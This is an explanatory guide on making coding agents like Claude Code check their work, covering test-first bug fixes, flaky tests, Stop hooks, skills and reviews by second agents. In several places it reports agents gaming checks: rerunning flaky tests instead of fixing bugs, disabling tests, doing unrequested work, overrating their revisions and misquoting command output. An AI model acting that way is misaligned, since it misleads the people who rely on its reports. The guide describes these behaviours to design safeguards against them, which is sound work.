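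A differential test can't find a mistake that both versions make, and it has nothing to compare for a new feature. It is most useful when behaviour should stay the same, especially if the written specification no longer matches what the system does. A simpler form for everyday changes is the prompt "Prove to me this works", which Anthropic's *Claude Code power user tips* suggests. Claude compares how the program behaves on the main branch, which holds the team's current version, and on the branch with the new work. Some differences are intentional, and Claude has to account for each one.

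### Fixing a bug with a failing test first

For bug fixes, Anthropic recommends writing the test before the repair. Applied to the booking form, the procedure is:

1. Ask Claude to reproduce the bug as a test. The test enters 29 February 2028 and expects the form to accept it.
2. Run the test on the unchanged code and confirm that it fails.
3. Read why it failed. The output should show that the form rejected the date. If the test failed because it misspelled the name of a file, it has not reached the bug.
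4. Commit the test, so that any later edit to it shows up in the project's history.
5. Ask Claude to make the test pass without changing it. A hook can block edits to test files during this step.
6. Run the rest of the suite to see whether the repair broke anything else.

Step 3 is easy to skip because everyone expected the test to fail. But a test with a misspelled file name will also fail, and it may pass as soon as someone corrects the spelling, even though the bug is still there. If a test passes straight away, either it doesn't reproduce the bug or the bug occurs only under other conditions.

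A test that existed before the fix, and that the agent couldn't rewrite, proves only that the reproduced case now works. Anthropic calls such a test "proof the bug is gone", which is too strong, because the faulty repair that allows 29 February every year would pass it too. The tests should therefore include a nearby case whose result must not change, such as the rejection of 29 February 2027. This test passes before the repair, because the faulty form rejects 29 February in every year, and it should still pass afterwards.

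The request for a check can be short. *Best Practices for Claude Code* replaces "fix the login bug" with a description of the symptom (login fails after a session times out), the folder to look in, and an instruction to write a failing test before fixing the problem.

### Rounds of screenshots for visual work

"Make the dashboard look better" is as vague as the first email request. *Best Practices for Claude Code* suggests giving Claude a picture of the intended design and asking it to build the page, take a screenshot, compare it with the picture, list the differences and fix them. The list turns a general impression into separate items that Claude can correct and a person can check.

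Claude might notice in its first screenshot of a new booking page that the price is missing and the calendar is too wide. It corrects both and takes another screenshot, which shows that the narrower calendar cuts off the names of the days. After another correction, the third screenshot matches the design. Anthropic says that two or three rounds are normal and that each should improve the result.

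Many more rounds probably won't help much, since the agents in Cao and colleagues' medical-image experiment gained most from their first look. Those agents also overrated their revisions, so a person should compare the final screenshot with the design instead of relying on Claude's claim that they match.

A program can also compare two screenshots pixel by pixel. This gives a definite result and detects tiny shifts, but the check may fail only because another computer draws the letters slightly differently. It works best for catching unintended changes to a finished page. A model is more useful when the target is a designer's sketch that the page will never match exactly.

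Neither method shows whether the page works. A screenshot of the booking page looks the same whether or not the button does anything, and it covers only one screen size and one state. The agent also has to try the page on a narrow screen, with no rooms available, and with an invalid date. To do this, it needs to control the running program. The Chrome extension lets it do so for web pages, and the Claude desktop app can start a web server and open the page in a built-in browser. A simulator does the same for phone apps.

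The agent must also know what to test. Osmani recommends a feature map, which lists the program's features as a user would describe them, how to reach each one, and the expected result. Without this list, an agent may test only the part it just changed.

### How flaky and slow tests change what the agent does

If a test fails and then passes on the same code, an agent may conclude that the failure didn't matter. Osmani warns that agents learn from flaky tests to rerun them instead of fixing the code. But real bugs can also cause intermittent failures. Suppose a bug lets two customers book the last room at the same moment, and a test for it fails half the time. An agent that allows itself three attempts will see at least one pass 87.5% of the time and leave the bug in place.

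Flaky failures make up 2% to 16% of test failures in large software projects, according to research cited in *AgentAssay* (2026). Agents may add to the problem when they write tests. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026), a study of open-source projects, flagged agents' tests as possibly flaky about 1.4 times as often as human ones. The main reasons were random values and the use of files. The study scanned the code, so it counted tests that looked suspicious rather than tests seen to fail at random. *On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests* (2026) found that model-written tests for database systems were often flakier than the existing ones. It advises developers to fix flaky tests before having a model generate more.

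Agents also repeat tests that aren't flaky. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,200 runs by Claude Code and a simpler agent. The agents reran identical tests on unchanged code in 50% to 83% of tasks, depending on the agent and model, with Claude Code at the lower end. These repeats accounted for up to 5.4% of the cost. The agent often didn't know the right command for the project's tests, or had cut off the output and needed to see it again. In one task, Claude Code ran the same test eight times and got the same missing-module error each time.

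Clear instructions prevent some of this. Anthropic advises listing each test command in CLAUDE.md with an example of healthy output. A general rule against repeating tests is less dependable. Hu and colleagues gave agents such a rule along with other advice on saving money, and repeats fell by 39% in the best case. In Claude Code, repeats fell by 5% on one set of tasks and rose by 46% on another, though the researchers caution that these counts are noisy.

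The agent should still be allowed to repeat tests, because repetition is the usual way to identify a flaky one. *Can We Classify Flaky Tests Using Only Test Code?* (2026) found that language models struggle to recognise a flaky test from its code alone. A reasonable instruction is to repeat a suspicious test a fixed number of times on unchanged code, report how often it failed, and not count a later pass as success. The team can then repair the test or take it out of the agent's loop. On industrial code, the automatic repair tool described in *FlakyGuard* (Li, Behrang and colleagues, 2025) repaired 47.6% of the flaky tests whose failures it could reproduce, and developers accepted 51.8% of the fixes.

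Slow tests cause a different problem. If the suite takes 20 minutes, an agent may make ten edits before running it, and any of the ten could have caused a failure. If the agent runs a ten-second check after each edit, the latest edit probably caused any new failure. It helps to give the agent a quick command for the part it is changing, even if the full suite still has to run before the commit.

### When no command can decide

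Some questions can't be answered mechanically, such as whether a set of tests is enough to show that a program meets a requirement. In *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'*, Matsakis (2026) handles these by having the agent write down its reasoning and the inputs it relied on, such as the requirement and the tests. CI then checks that this record exists and that the inputs are still accurate. If someone changes the requirement, the check fails and the agent has to reconsider its answer.

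CI can't check whether the reasoning is sound, so a passing check means only that the agent gave reasons and that their basis hasn't changed. But the record gives a person or another agent something specific to examine later. Matsakis expects repeated reviews to find things the agent originally overlooked, particularly as models improve.

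## Making the check run every time

Even a good check is useless if the agent finishes without running it, and models differ widely in how often they test their own work. In *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*, Canedo (2026) logged what six models did before declaring a program finished.

The Siemens study was mainly about how to describe a program's design to an agent. Each model built the same task-management service 15 times, three times from each of five descriptions that held the same information in different formats. Every trial began in an empty folder with the same prompt. The agent had up to 50 turns to read and write files and run commands. The software around it recorded every run of the compiler and of a demo script that tried out the finished service. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then scored each program from 1 to 10 without being told which description the agent had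 received.

| Model | Trials in which it ran the demo, of 15 | Compiler runs per trial | Compiler runs that passed | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 (100%) | 5.1 | 53% | 8.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12 (80%) | 8.6 | 61% | 6.55 |
| GPT-5 | 8 (53%) | 4.1 | 13% | 7.08 |
| GPT-5-mini | 6 (40%) | 4.7 | 17% | 6.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 (20%) | 3.7 | 22% | 6.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 (0%) | 2.1 | 10% | 6.35 |

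Canedo reports no significance tests, but the gap between Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 is too large to attribute to chance (p = 0.006 by Fisher's exact test). The two-trial gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini could easily be luck. Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to compile its program about twice per trial, and a tenth of those attempts succeeded, or roughly one clean compile in every five trials. It probably ended most trials without a successful compile.

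The demo rate matches the scores only loosely, although Canedo treats it as a sign of a model's ability and says it tracks quality closely. Haiku ran the demo more often than GPT-5 but scored lower, and Flash never ran it but scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro. All the trials involved one modest program, and newer models may test more often. Still, someone who gives two agents the same task can't assume both will try out the result.

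### One command and a few lines of instructions

The set-up that Anthropic recommends begins with a single command that runs the checks and exits with an error if any of them fails. For the booking site, a programmer could put the commands in a Makefile, a file of named tasks for the tool `make`:

```make
check:
	npm run build
	npm run lint
	npm test
	@echo "All checks passed"
```

`make check` stops at the first command that fails and reports the failure. By default, a plain shell script carries on after an error and reports only the result of its last command, so if the tests fail and a linter then passes, the script reports success. Starting a simple script with `set -e` prevents this. Shortening the output can also hide a failure, because `npm test | tail -20` normally returns the result of `tail`, which succeeds whether or not the tests pass. Breaking the code on purpose once is a good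 way to confirm that the command fails when it should.

The commands then go into CLAUDE.md, each with an example of healthy output. A block for the booking site, modelled on Anthropic's, might read:

```markdown
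## Checks

- Everything: `make check` (last line: "All checks passed")
- Date code only: `npm test -- dates` (24 passed, 0 failed)

Run `make check` before you say that a task is finished,
and include the end of its output in your answer.
If a check fails, repair the code and leave the test alone.
```

The healthy output helps because some test tools return a success exit code even when they find no tests, for instance after someone renames a folder. If the healthy output shows 24 passes, an agent that sees none has a reason to look again.

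Asking for the output also saves the reader work. Anthropic points out that reviewing evidence is faster than rerunning the check, and that it works for sessions nobody watched. But the model writes the final answer, so output quoted there may differ from what the command printed. If something seems wrong, the reader can find the original output in the session transcript.

Anthropic warns that Claude overlooks rules in a CLAUDE.md that is too long, and suggests cutting every line whose removal wouldn't cause a mistake. Adding "IMPORTANT" to a rule can help. It can also help to add an instruction to keep the test commands when Claude Code compacts a long conversation, which means replacing it with a summary to free space. The user can type `/context` to check whether Claude Code has loaded the file.

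### From a request to a gate

Anthropic's current documentation describes four ways of making a check hold Claude back from finishing:

| Method | How it works | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A request in the prompt | Claude runs the check and keeps correcting its work | Claude can overlook the request |
| A `/goal` condition | After every turn, a separate model judges whether Claude has met the condition | The judge sees only what is in the conversation |
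| A Stop hook | A script runs the check and keeps the turn from ending until it passes | Claude Code overrides it after eight blocks in a row |
| A second opinion | A fresh model tries to refute the result | It is a judgement, which the next section takes up |

The request needs no preparation and suits a session that someone is watching. The others take more setting up but need less attention later.

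A `/goal` condition has to be something that Claude's own output can demonstrate, because the judging model doesn't run commands or open files. Anthropic recommends naming a measurable end state, the way to prove it and anything that must stay unchanged. For the booking form, the user could type:

```text
/goal `make check` exits 0 and no file in tests/ has changed, or stop after 20 turns
```

If Claude makes another edit after the checks pass, the conversation still contains the passing result. The judge may detect that the edit came later, but it can't rerun the checks. A Stop hook runs them on the final files.

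According to Anthropic, `/loop` repeats a prompt at time intervals until the user stops it or Claude decides the work is done, so it doesn't require Claude to pass a check.

### Writing the hook

Hooks live in a settings file, such as `.claude/settings.json` in the project. This entry runs a script whenever Claude is about to end its turn, and gives it up to five minutes:

```json
{
  "hooks": {
    "Stop": [
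      {
        "hooks": [
          {
            "type": "command",
            "command": "bash \"$CLAUDE_PROJECT_DIR/.claude/hooks/check.sh\"",
            "timeout": 300
          }
        ]
      }
    ]
  }
}
```

The script's exit code decides what happens next. As claude.nagdy.me, an independent course on Claude Code, explains, 0 lets Claude stop and 2 sends it back to work. Other codes normally produce only a warning. Most test tools report failure with a 1, so a hook that simply runs `npm test` would watch the tests fail and let Claude finish anyway. A setting called `onFailure` can make other kinds of hook block in that case, but it has no effect on Stop hooks. The script therefore has to translate the result:

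```bash
#!/bin/bash
cd "$CLAUDE_PROJECT_DIR" || exit 2
if ! output=$(make check 2>&1); then
  echo "$output" | tail -n 40 >&2
  exit 2
fi
```

When the checks fail, the script sends the last 40 lines of output to the error stream, where Claude Code looks for the reason. Claude can write a hook like this on request, and `/hooks` lists the ones in place. The hook is worth testing the same way as the command, by breaking the code, asking Claude for something trivial and seeing whether Claude can stop.

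A Stop hook fires at the end of every turn, including turns in which Claude only answered a question or paused to ask one. Running a 20-minute test suite that often would make Claude Code unbearable to use. A team can run quick checks in the Stop hook and slow ones at another time, such as before a push. A `PreToolUse` hook runs before Claude uses a tool, and the filter `"if": "Bash(git push*)"` limits it to commands that send commits to the shared repository. `onFailure` does work here, so setting it to `"block"` stops the push if the script exits with code 1.

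A PostToolUse hook, the type Cherny uses for formatting, runs after each edit and suits a linter. If the hook rejects an edit, the turn ends immediately unless `continueOnBlock` is on. With that setting on, Claude sees the reason and can correct the edit.

Claude can overlook an instruction, but a hook runs automatically. Only hooks that run ordinary commands apply a fixed rule. Others ask a model to judge, and its answer can vary from one run to the next. A hook can't make a weak check stronger, and it can't guarantee that the work passes, because Claude Code lets the turn end after eight consecutive blocks. A person who comes back to a finished session should still look at the result of the last check.

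### Putting longer procedures into skills

Some checks take more than a single command. To test a booking, for example, Claude has to start the site, fill in the form and look at what the program stored. Instructions for this would take up context in every session if they were in CLAUDE.md. A skill avoids this because Claude Code loads its body only when Claude or the user calls it.

The built-in skill `/verify` covers the general case by building and running the program to confirm that a change does what it should, without falling back on tests or type checks. According to Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*, the built-in version runs only when the user types the command. It works out how to launch the program from files such as the README, but this becomes unreliable if the program needs a database or a build in several steps. Running `/run-skill-generator` once gets the program running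 from a clean environment and records the steps that worked.

If `/verify` has no recorded steps, it writes its own in `.claude/skills/verify/SKILL.md`. When this file is at the top level of the project, it replaces the built-in skill. Since version 2.1.286, Claude Code also instructs Claude to run a project's own `verify` skill before each commit, unless the change only touches documentation or tests. The skill must exist when the session starts, and Claude must have permission to call it. The built-in `/verify` doesn't trigger this instruction, so a team that wants the check before each commit should record the steps and commit the file. Claude can still miss the instruction.

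A team can also write its own skill. For the booking site it could be this short:

```markdown
---
name: verify-booking
description: Make a real booking in the running site. Use when a
  change touches the booking form, dates or prices.
---
1. Start the site with `make dev`.
2. Book one night from 28 February 2028.
3. Confirm that the page gives 29 February as the checkout date,
   and that the bookings table contains the same date.
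4. Report what you saw at each step. Fix any mismatch and repeat.
```

A skill's description matters as much as its steps, because Claude scans the descriptions to decide which skill fits a request. With a description like "Tests bookings", Claude would have to guess when the skill applies.

Anthropic's *Lessons from building Claude Code* (2026) reports that verification skills had the most measurable effect on the quality of Claude's output of all the skills used inside the company, though it gives no figures. It suggests that they may be worth a week of an engineer's time. The article also recommends listing known traps in each skill. For example, a test system returns the success code 200 even when it has not processed a payment, so the skill directs Claude to a database table that shows what really happened. Without that note, Claude could run the check every time and still wrongly conclude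 that the payment had gone through.

### When each check should run

Anthropic distinguishes four arrangements for a skill that checks work.

A **standalone** check runs only when someone calls it. This suits an occasional job that many kinds of work might need, such as a security scan or a test of whether blind users can operate the site, but someone has to remember to run it. A check that a programmer calls after every change should be automated.

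An **embedded** check is part of the skill that produces the work. A skill that creates a new page component might end with an instruction to run the linter on the new file and fix any errors. Nobody has to remember to run the check, but it covers only that one workflow. The team must also be able to edit the skill, which is a problem if it came with a plugin, because an update would overwrite their changes.

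With **chained** checks, one skill calls the next. Members of the Claude Code team run `/code-review` to find bugs, `/simplify` to tidy the code and a `/verify` skill to try the result, followed by a design check if the change affects the interface. A team can also add a check to a skill it can't edit by writing a small skill that calls the original and then the check. Chains use more tokens, and they are inconvenient if people often want just one step.

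A check that runs on every pull request covers everyone's changes, even when the author forgets to run it. GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, can start Claude with the same skill that programmers use on their own machines. Anthropic advises waiting until the procedure is stable, because once it runs on pull requests, every adjustment affects the whole team.

The Claude Code team checks its work at several of these points. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes how Claude runs the tests, the build and the linter before a pull request exists. CI then repeats the checks on several platforms, and a failure blocks the merge. Just before merging, the checks run once more with the change applied to the latest version of the main branch. This last run can catch changes that pass separately but break the program together, such as when one programmer renames a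 function while another adds a call to its old name.

Claude can also respond to failures in CI. Osmani (2026) explains in *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* that `/ship` commits the current work, opens a pull request, reviews it and then watches it for up to seven days, working on failed checks, conflicts and comments. If a pull request is already open, the command is `/steward`. `/ship` won't commit pending changes in a public repository, and it never commits changes to CLAUDE.md or anything in `.claude/`, so a new hook or skill has to be committed by hand.

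Anthropic suggests testing whether the set-up works by tracking the share of agent-written changes that pass CI on the first attempt. This share should rise if the agent runs the same checks beforehand.

### How many attempts before calling a person

A gate that blocks an agent until the check passes can keep it working all night. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) mentions a pull request at Anthropic that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. In Canedo's study, Haiku 4.5 often got stuck in a cycle where fixing one compiler error introduced another. It used 735,000 tokens per trial, 15% more than Sonnet 4.6, and produced worse programs.

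*Models should verify each other*, a set of course slides from UT Austin, recommends limiting the number of review rounds. When the agents reach the limit, they must either settle the matter with evidence or hand it to a person.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why a low limit is sensible. Suppose an agent can solve 80% of its tasks, with an even chance of success at each attempt, and can never solve the other 20%. Before the first attempt, its chance of succeeding is 40%. Each failure makes it more likely that the task is one of the impossible ones:

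| Failed attempts so far | Chance that the task is impossible for the agent | Chance that the next attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 40% |
| 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 67% | 17% |
| 8 | 98% | 0.8% |

After three failures, a further attempt succeeds one time in six. By the eighth, when Claude Code overrides a Stop hook, further attempts gain almost nothing. The right limit depends on how much an attempt costs and whether the agent is making progress. An agent that has reduced 40 failing tests to 3 should probably continue, while one that has seen the same error twice may already need help.

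A `/goal` condition can include its own limit, as in the example above. For a Stop hook, the script can count failures in a file named after the session ID, which Claude Code provides in `CLAUDE_CODE_SESSION_ID`. If the limit is three, the script returns 0 after the third failure and lets Claude stop. The work is then unfinished, so CI must still block the merge, and CLAUDE.md should ask Claude to say that the work is unfinished and to report the last error and what it has tried.

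Some problems need a person straight away. The agent can't supply a missing password or install software without permission, however many times it tries. Testing also can't settle decisions that only the hotel can make, such as when to send the reminder in years without a 29 February.

### How Spotify built its verifiers

Spotify uses agents to change thousands of software components without a person supervising each session. Its *Background Coding Agents* describes three ways this can go wrong. If the agent produces no pull request, someone can make the change by hand. A pull request that fails CI is more annoying, because an engineer has to decide whether half-broken code is worth repairing. The worst outcome is a pull request that passes CI but is wrong, because reviewers can easily miss it among thousands of others.

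Spotify uses programs it calls verifiers to format, build and test the code. The files in a project determine which verifiers run. For example, a `pom.xml` file shows that the component uses Maven, a build tool for Java, so the Maven verifier runs. The agent sees only a general tool for checking its work and doesn't need to know which commands the tool runs. This differs from Anthropic's advice to list every command in CLAUDE.md, but it makes sense for a company that would otherwise have to maintain such lists for thousands of components. The drawback is that the agent has less freedom to run a single test while it looks for a fault.

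The verifiers also shorten the output. Many use text patterns to pick out the relevant error messages, and they return only a very short message when everything passes. Spotify found this work tedious but very effective. At ten tokens a line, five runs that each produce a 2,000-line build log would take up 100,000 tokens of the context window, while ten relevant lines from each run would take up only 500. A pattern can discard the one line that explains the failure, so it would be prudent to save the full log where the agent can open it.

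The agent can call the verifiers at any time. In Claude Code, a Stop hook also runs all the relevant ones before the agent opens a pull request. If any of them fails, the pull request isn't opened and the user gets an error message. The hook therefore addresses the second kind of failure, in which half-broken code reaches an engineer.

Running the check every time does little about changes that pass the tests but are still wrong. To catch these, Spotify added a model that compares the change with the original request, mainly because some agents did things nobody had asked for, such as disabling flaky tests. This judge rejects about a quarter of sessions, and the agent corrects course in half of those, leaving roughly one session in eight without an acceptable result. Spotify had not yet evaluated the judge, so it is unclear how many of the rejections were justified.

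Spotify says that without these loops its agents often produce code that doesn't work, though it publishes no comparison. The verifiers ran only on Linux computers with one type of processor, so the agents couldn't use them to check iPhone apps, which need a Mac to build.

### Turning repeated corrections into rules

In January, Cherny's team dealt with a mistake by adding a line to CLAUDE.md. Anthropic's course material *AI in the PR review loop* now sets the threshold for adding a correction at the second time a reviewer flags the same mistake. Osmani suggests either a more explicit rule in CLAUDE.md or a hook, and says that this "(mostly)" stops the problem from recurring.

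In July 2026 Cherny argued for turning repeated corrections into lint rules and CI steps. A lint rule takes up no space until someone breaks it and applies equally to people and other coding agents, whereas a line in CLAUDE.md takes up space in every session, competes with the other lines and depends on Claude to apply it.

Suppose Claude keeps writing `new Date()` in the booking code, which uses the clock of whichever computer runs it, although the hotel wants every date in its own time zone. After the second correction, the team could add this rule to ESLint, a linter for JavaScript:

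```json
"no-restricted-syntax": ["error", {
  "selector": "NewExpression[callee.name='Date']",
  "message": "Use hotelDate() from src/dates.js instead."
}]
```

The next time Claude writes `new Date()`, `make check` fails and the error message gives the replacement. The team needs to exempt `src/dates.js`, because `hotelDate()` has to create a date there. The team can then delete the corresponding line from CLAUDE.md.

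Automated checks work for mistakes that a program can recognise. "Don't use this function here" makes a good lint rule, and "every database change must come with a way to undo it" could be a step in CI. "Keep error messages friendly" has to stay in CLAUDE.md or a skill, because no linter can reliably tell whether a message is friendly. Rules also need upkeep. Unlike a vague sentence in CLAUDE.md, a rule that rejects good code will push the agent into awkward workarounds every time.

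## Having a second agent check the result

A language model can judge things that a linter can't, such as whether an error message is friendly or a function is easy to follow. It can also judge whether a change fits the design of the program, and whether it does what the user asked for and nothing more. Suppose Claude makes the booking form accept 29 February and also rewrites the price calculation because it looked untidy. Every test may still pass, so the second agent has to compare the change with the request to notice the extra work, as Spotify's judge does.

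When a command can answer a question, Claude Code should still run it instead of relying on a second agent. But reviewing models also look for ordinary bugs that no test covers, and most of the research is about how well they find them.

### What the reviewer sees and who decides

| Arrangement | What the reviewer sees | What it may do | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier subagent (same model) | The change and the project's files, in a fresh context window | Report findings | The main session or the user |
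| Grader with a rubric | The result and a written list of criteria | Send failed work back | The grader, by the rubric |
| A different model | The change, the request and the project's files | Report findings | The writer answers, and a person settles disputes |
| A team of agents | The pull request and the whole code base | Post comments | Usually a person |

The quickest way to get a fresh reviewer in Claude Code is to type `/code-review`. According to Anthropic's *Code Review* documentation, the command starts a background subagent that examines the branch's new commits and any uncommitted edits, then returns its findings to the conversation. With `--fix`, the command also edits the code, and somebody still has to review those edits.

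Claude Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic hosts the agents, offers the second arrangement. A separate grader compares the result with a rubric and, as Anthropic explains, failures go back for rework automatically. Anthropic has reported gains of up to ten points from a separate grader. "The code is clean" is a poor criterion because the grader has to invent its own standard. A rubric for the booking site could be more specific:

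- Every error message names the field and tells the customer what to do next.
- The change edits no file that the request didn't require.
- No new function repeats something that `src/dates.js` already does.

A reviewer can only apply rules it has seen. In an example from Anthropic's course, a reviewer reads the project's plan as well as the code change, and objects that a page fetches data every time it redraws. The plan requires the page to store the data because the system behind it allows only 50 requests a second.

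The course also warns that GitHub can count a bot's approval as one of the approvals a pull request needs, so a team that wants a person to decide should require approval from the code's owners.

### Whether a model can find its own mistakes

*Code Review & Test Time Compute* (Rais, 2026) summarises posts from 10 March 2026 in which Cherny argued for separate reviewers. He said that one agent can cause a bug and another run of the same model can find it, much as a colleague may find a bug that he missed himself. He recommended several "uncorrelated context windows". But unlike a colleague, a second run of Claude has the same training as the first, so it might favour the first run's work or overlook the same things.

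Favouritism seems to be the smaller problem. *Style, Not Self* (2026) had models choose between two solutions to short Python exercises without knowing who wrote them. Claude Haiku preferred its own solution to DeepSeek's 75.2% of the time, but Gemini and DeepSeek also preferred Claude's, 63.4% and 64.2% of the time. DeepSeek, which writes terse code, preferred the other model's solution in every pairing. After the researchers removed surface differences in style, no significant preference for a model's own code remained. A team that wants a model to choose between two versions of a program should put both through the same formatter first.

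Shared blind spots are harder to rule out. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write ten pieces of Python code, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts, then plant five errors in each. Several models reviewed this work under ten sets of conditions, with 90 sessions per set. Song scored each review by F1, which is high only if the reviewer finds many of the planted errors and raises few other points.

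Claude scored about the same when it reviewed work in a new session (28.6%) as in the conversation that had produced the work (27.1%), and the gap could easily be chance. In new sessions, it found a slightly smaller share of the errors but raised fewer false alarms. A subagent that also received the original request, the condition most like a verifier subagent, scored 23.8%. Only a second review in the same conversation scored significantly worse than a new session, at 21.7%.

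Song also counted how many distinct errors two reviews found in total. If the reviews are uncorrelated, the second should find errors the first missed at the same rate as it finds errors in general. The last column below gives the total expected in that case, calculated from Song's counts.

| Reviews | Errors found, of 150 | Expected if uncorrelated |
|---|---|---|
| One by Claude in a fresh session | 56 | |
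| One by GPT-5.4 | 64 | |
| Two by Claude in fresh sessions | 64 | 74 to 79 |
| One by each model | 85 | 96 |

A second Claude review found 8 more errors, where uncorrelated reviews would have found about 20 more. A GPT-5.4 review found 29 more, where 40 would have been expected. Some errors are hard for any reviewer to find, which would explain part of both shortfalls, but the two Claude reviews overlapped more than the Claude and GPT-5.4 reviews did. Cherny is right that another run can find something new, but the context windows in this experiment were far from uncorrelated.

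The advantage of mixing models may come from one model being a better reviewer. On the 29 pieces of work with complete data, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. The Claude results are also shaky. The three sets of fresh reviews found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the comparison uses the best set. Song could not check the Claude records against the model's raw output. A program matched the findings to the planted errors, and it may have undercounted Claude's because many of its reviews were in English while all the work was in Korean.

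*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models on 116 medium and hard programming-contest problems. One model wrote a solution. A reviewer, which could not run anything, read the problem and the draft and returned either the same program or a corrected one. Hidden tests then checked whether the final program was right.

| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
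|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% (3 fixed, 3 broken) | 82.8% (3 fixed, 13 broken) |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% (26 fixed, 5 broken) | 84.5% (21 fixed, 6 broken) |

GPT-5.5 repaired 21 of its own 33 failures, which supports Cherny's claim that the same model can find its own bugs. However, the experiment did not include a blind retry like the ones İşcan and Verma used, so some of the gain may come from another attempt. At least one repair only removed formatting marks that had kept the test program from reading the solution.

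Review by a different model helped when the reviewer was the stronger of the two and did harm when it was the weaker. In the cases that Xiang and colleagues read, harmful reviews tended to replace a working design, while helpful ones repaired a detail. GPT-5.5 with a Claude review did no better than Claude alone and cost about twice as much per task ($0.44 against $0.23). Someone who can use the stronger model to write may not need the second model, at least for self-contained problems like these.

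*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's coding agent and its code reviewer use the same underlying model. In daily use, the reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that the agent had written entirely by itself, and 46% of those comments led to a change in the code, compared with 53% of its comments on pull requests written by people. In a separate test, the reviewer found more of the known bugs in human code than in the model's own code. Shared blind spots could explain both gaps, although the bugs in the two kinds of code may simply differ. The test also can't measure the whole problem, because it included only bugs that an earlier reviewing model had found and so left out any that every version of the model misses.

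A bug in Claude Code shows that a newer model can sometimes fill such a gap. The bug made Claude forgetful and repetitive by repeatedly discarding its earlier reasoning. Anthropic says the faulty change passed several human and automated reviews, as well as unit tests. The vendor Tenki reports that Anthropic later ran its own reviewer on the same pull requests. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had the full repository to read, and Opus 4.6 did not. Tenki concludes that teams shouldn't rely on one company's reviewer, but the model that found this bug was also Anthropic's.

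The evidence favours using the strongest available model as the reviewer, whichever company makes it. If a missed bug would be serious, a second review by a different strong model will probably help more than a repeat by the first. But a different model also raises new false alarms. In Song's experiment, about 9% of other models' false alarms came from gaps in the reviewer's knowledge, and most of these were claims that a real tool or feature did not exist.

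### What Anthropic has published about Code Review

Anthropic launched Code Review, its managed team of reviewing agents, in March 2026. Each agent looks for a different kind of problem in the pull request and the surrounding code. A verification step then tests the suspected bugs against how the code behaves. The service removes duplicates, ranks the remaining bugs by severity and posts them as comments. Cat Wu, who leads product for Claude Code, said at an event hosted by the publisher O'Reilly that five to ten agents work in parallel. She said her team had plotted the number of agents against the share of bugs found and picked a setting that finds a very high share.

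Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* gives these figures from the company's own use:

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Pull requests that get substantive review comments | 54%, up from 16% before |
| Pull requests over 1,000 lines with findings | 84%, with 7.5 findings on average |
| Pull requests under 50 lines with findings | 31%, with 0.5 findings on average |
| Findings that engineers marked incorrect | Under 1% |
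| Average time | About 20 minutes |
| Average cost | $15 to $25 |

The increase from 16% to 54% means more pull requests receive comments, but it doesn't measure how many bugs those comments prevented. The rate of under 1% leaves out any wrong comments that engineers ignored without marking. At OpenAI, over 80% of reactions to the reviewer's comments were positive, but only about half the comments led to a change. Anthropic doesn't say what share of its reviewers' findings engineers acted on, or how many bugs the reviewers missed.

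Anthropic has published one figure on missed bugs. Clinton, the company's deputy chief information security officer, estimates in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that its automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. He also says that narrowly focused review agents "do not share biases and blindspots", but offers no data for this. Song's results make the claim doubtful when the agents all run the same model, although giving each a different task may still reduce the overlap.

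Cherny merged roughly 60 pull requests per week in December 2025. Reviewing them at $15 to $25 each would cost $900 to $1,500 a week. The cost multiplies if the service reviews every push.

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, built a cheaper system with models from several developers. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) covers 131,246 reviews of 48,095 pull requests in one month. The average review cost $1.19 and produced 1.2 findings, and reviews typically took under four minutes. Pull requests averaged 2.7 reviews each, or about $3.25. These costs leave out one model that Cloudflare runs on its own platform and counts as free. Small changes get two agents, and large or security-sensitive ones get at least seven. Neither company reports how many bugs its system misses, so there is no way to tell whether Anthropic's extra spending buys a better review.

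Cloudflare also lets its system decide on changes, using a rubric. The system approves a change if it has only minor suggestions, withdraws approval if several warnings suggest a pattern of risk, and blocks the merge if it finds anything critical. Engineers overrode it on 0.6% of pull requests, partly because the rubric favors approval, so there is often nothing to override. Cloudflare says its AI reviewers regularly struggle with the reasons behind a design, effects on other systems, and bugs that depend on timing.

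Anthropic's service never approves or blocks a pull request, but the Claude Code team relies more heavily on automated review for its own code. Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, quotes Wu as saying that a code owner still reviews critical changes to the core, while automated review alone covers some outer parts of the product. The team took more than six months to reach this point. They first had people review everything, then dropped human review for files where the automated reviewer had caught every issue they knew of. When a change causes an incident, they add it to the tests for future versions of the reviewer.

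Anthropic aims to find as many bugs as possible, while OpenAI accepts missing a few more to avoid false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues reason that a comment is worth posting if its expected benefit exceeds the effort of checking it plus the expected harm of a false alarm. Suppose catching a real bug saves an hour, checking a comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten. A comment about a possible bug is then worth posting if it has more than a 21% chance of being right. A style comment that saves five minutes isn't worth posting even if it is certainly right, because checking it takes just as long.

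### A review that comes to an end

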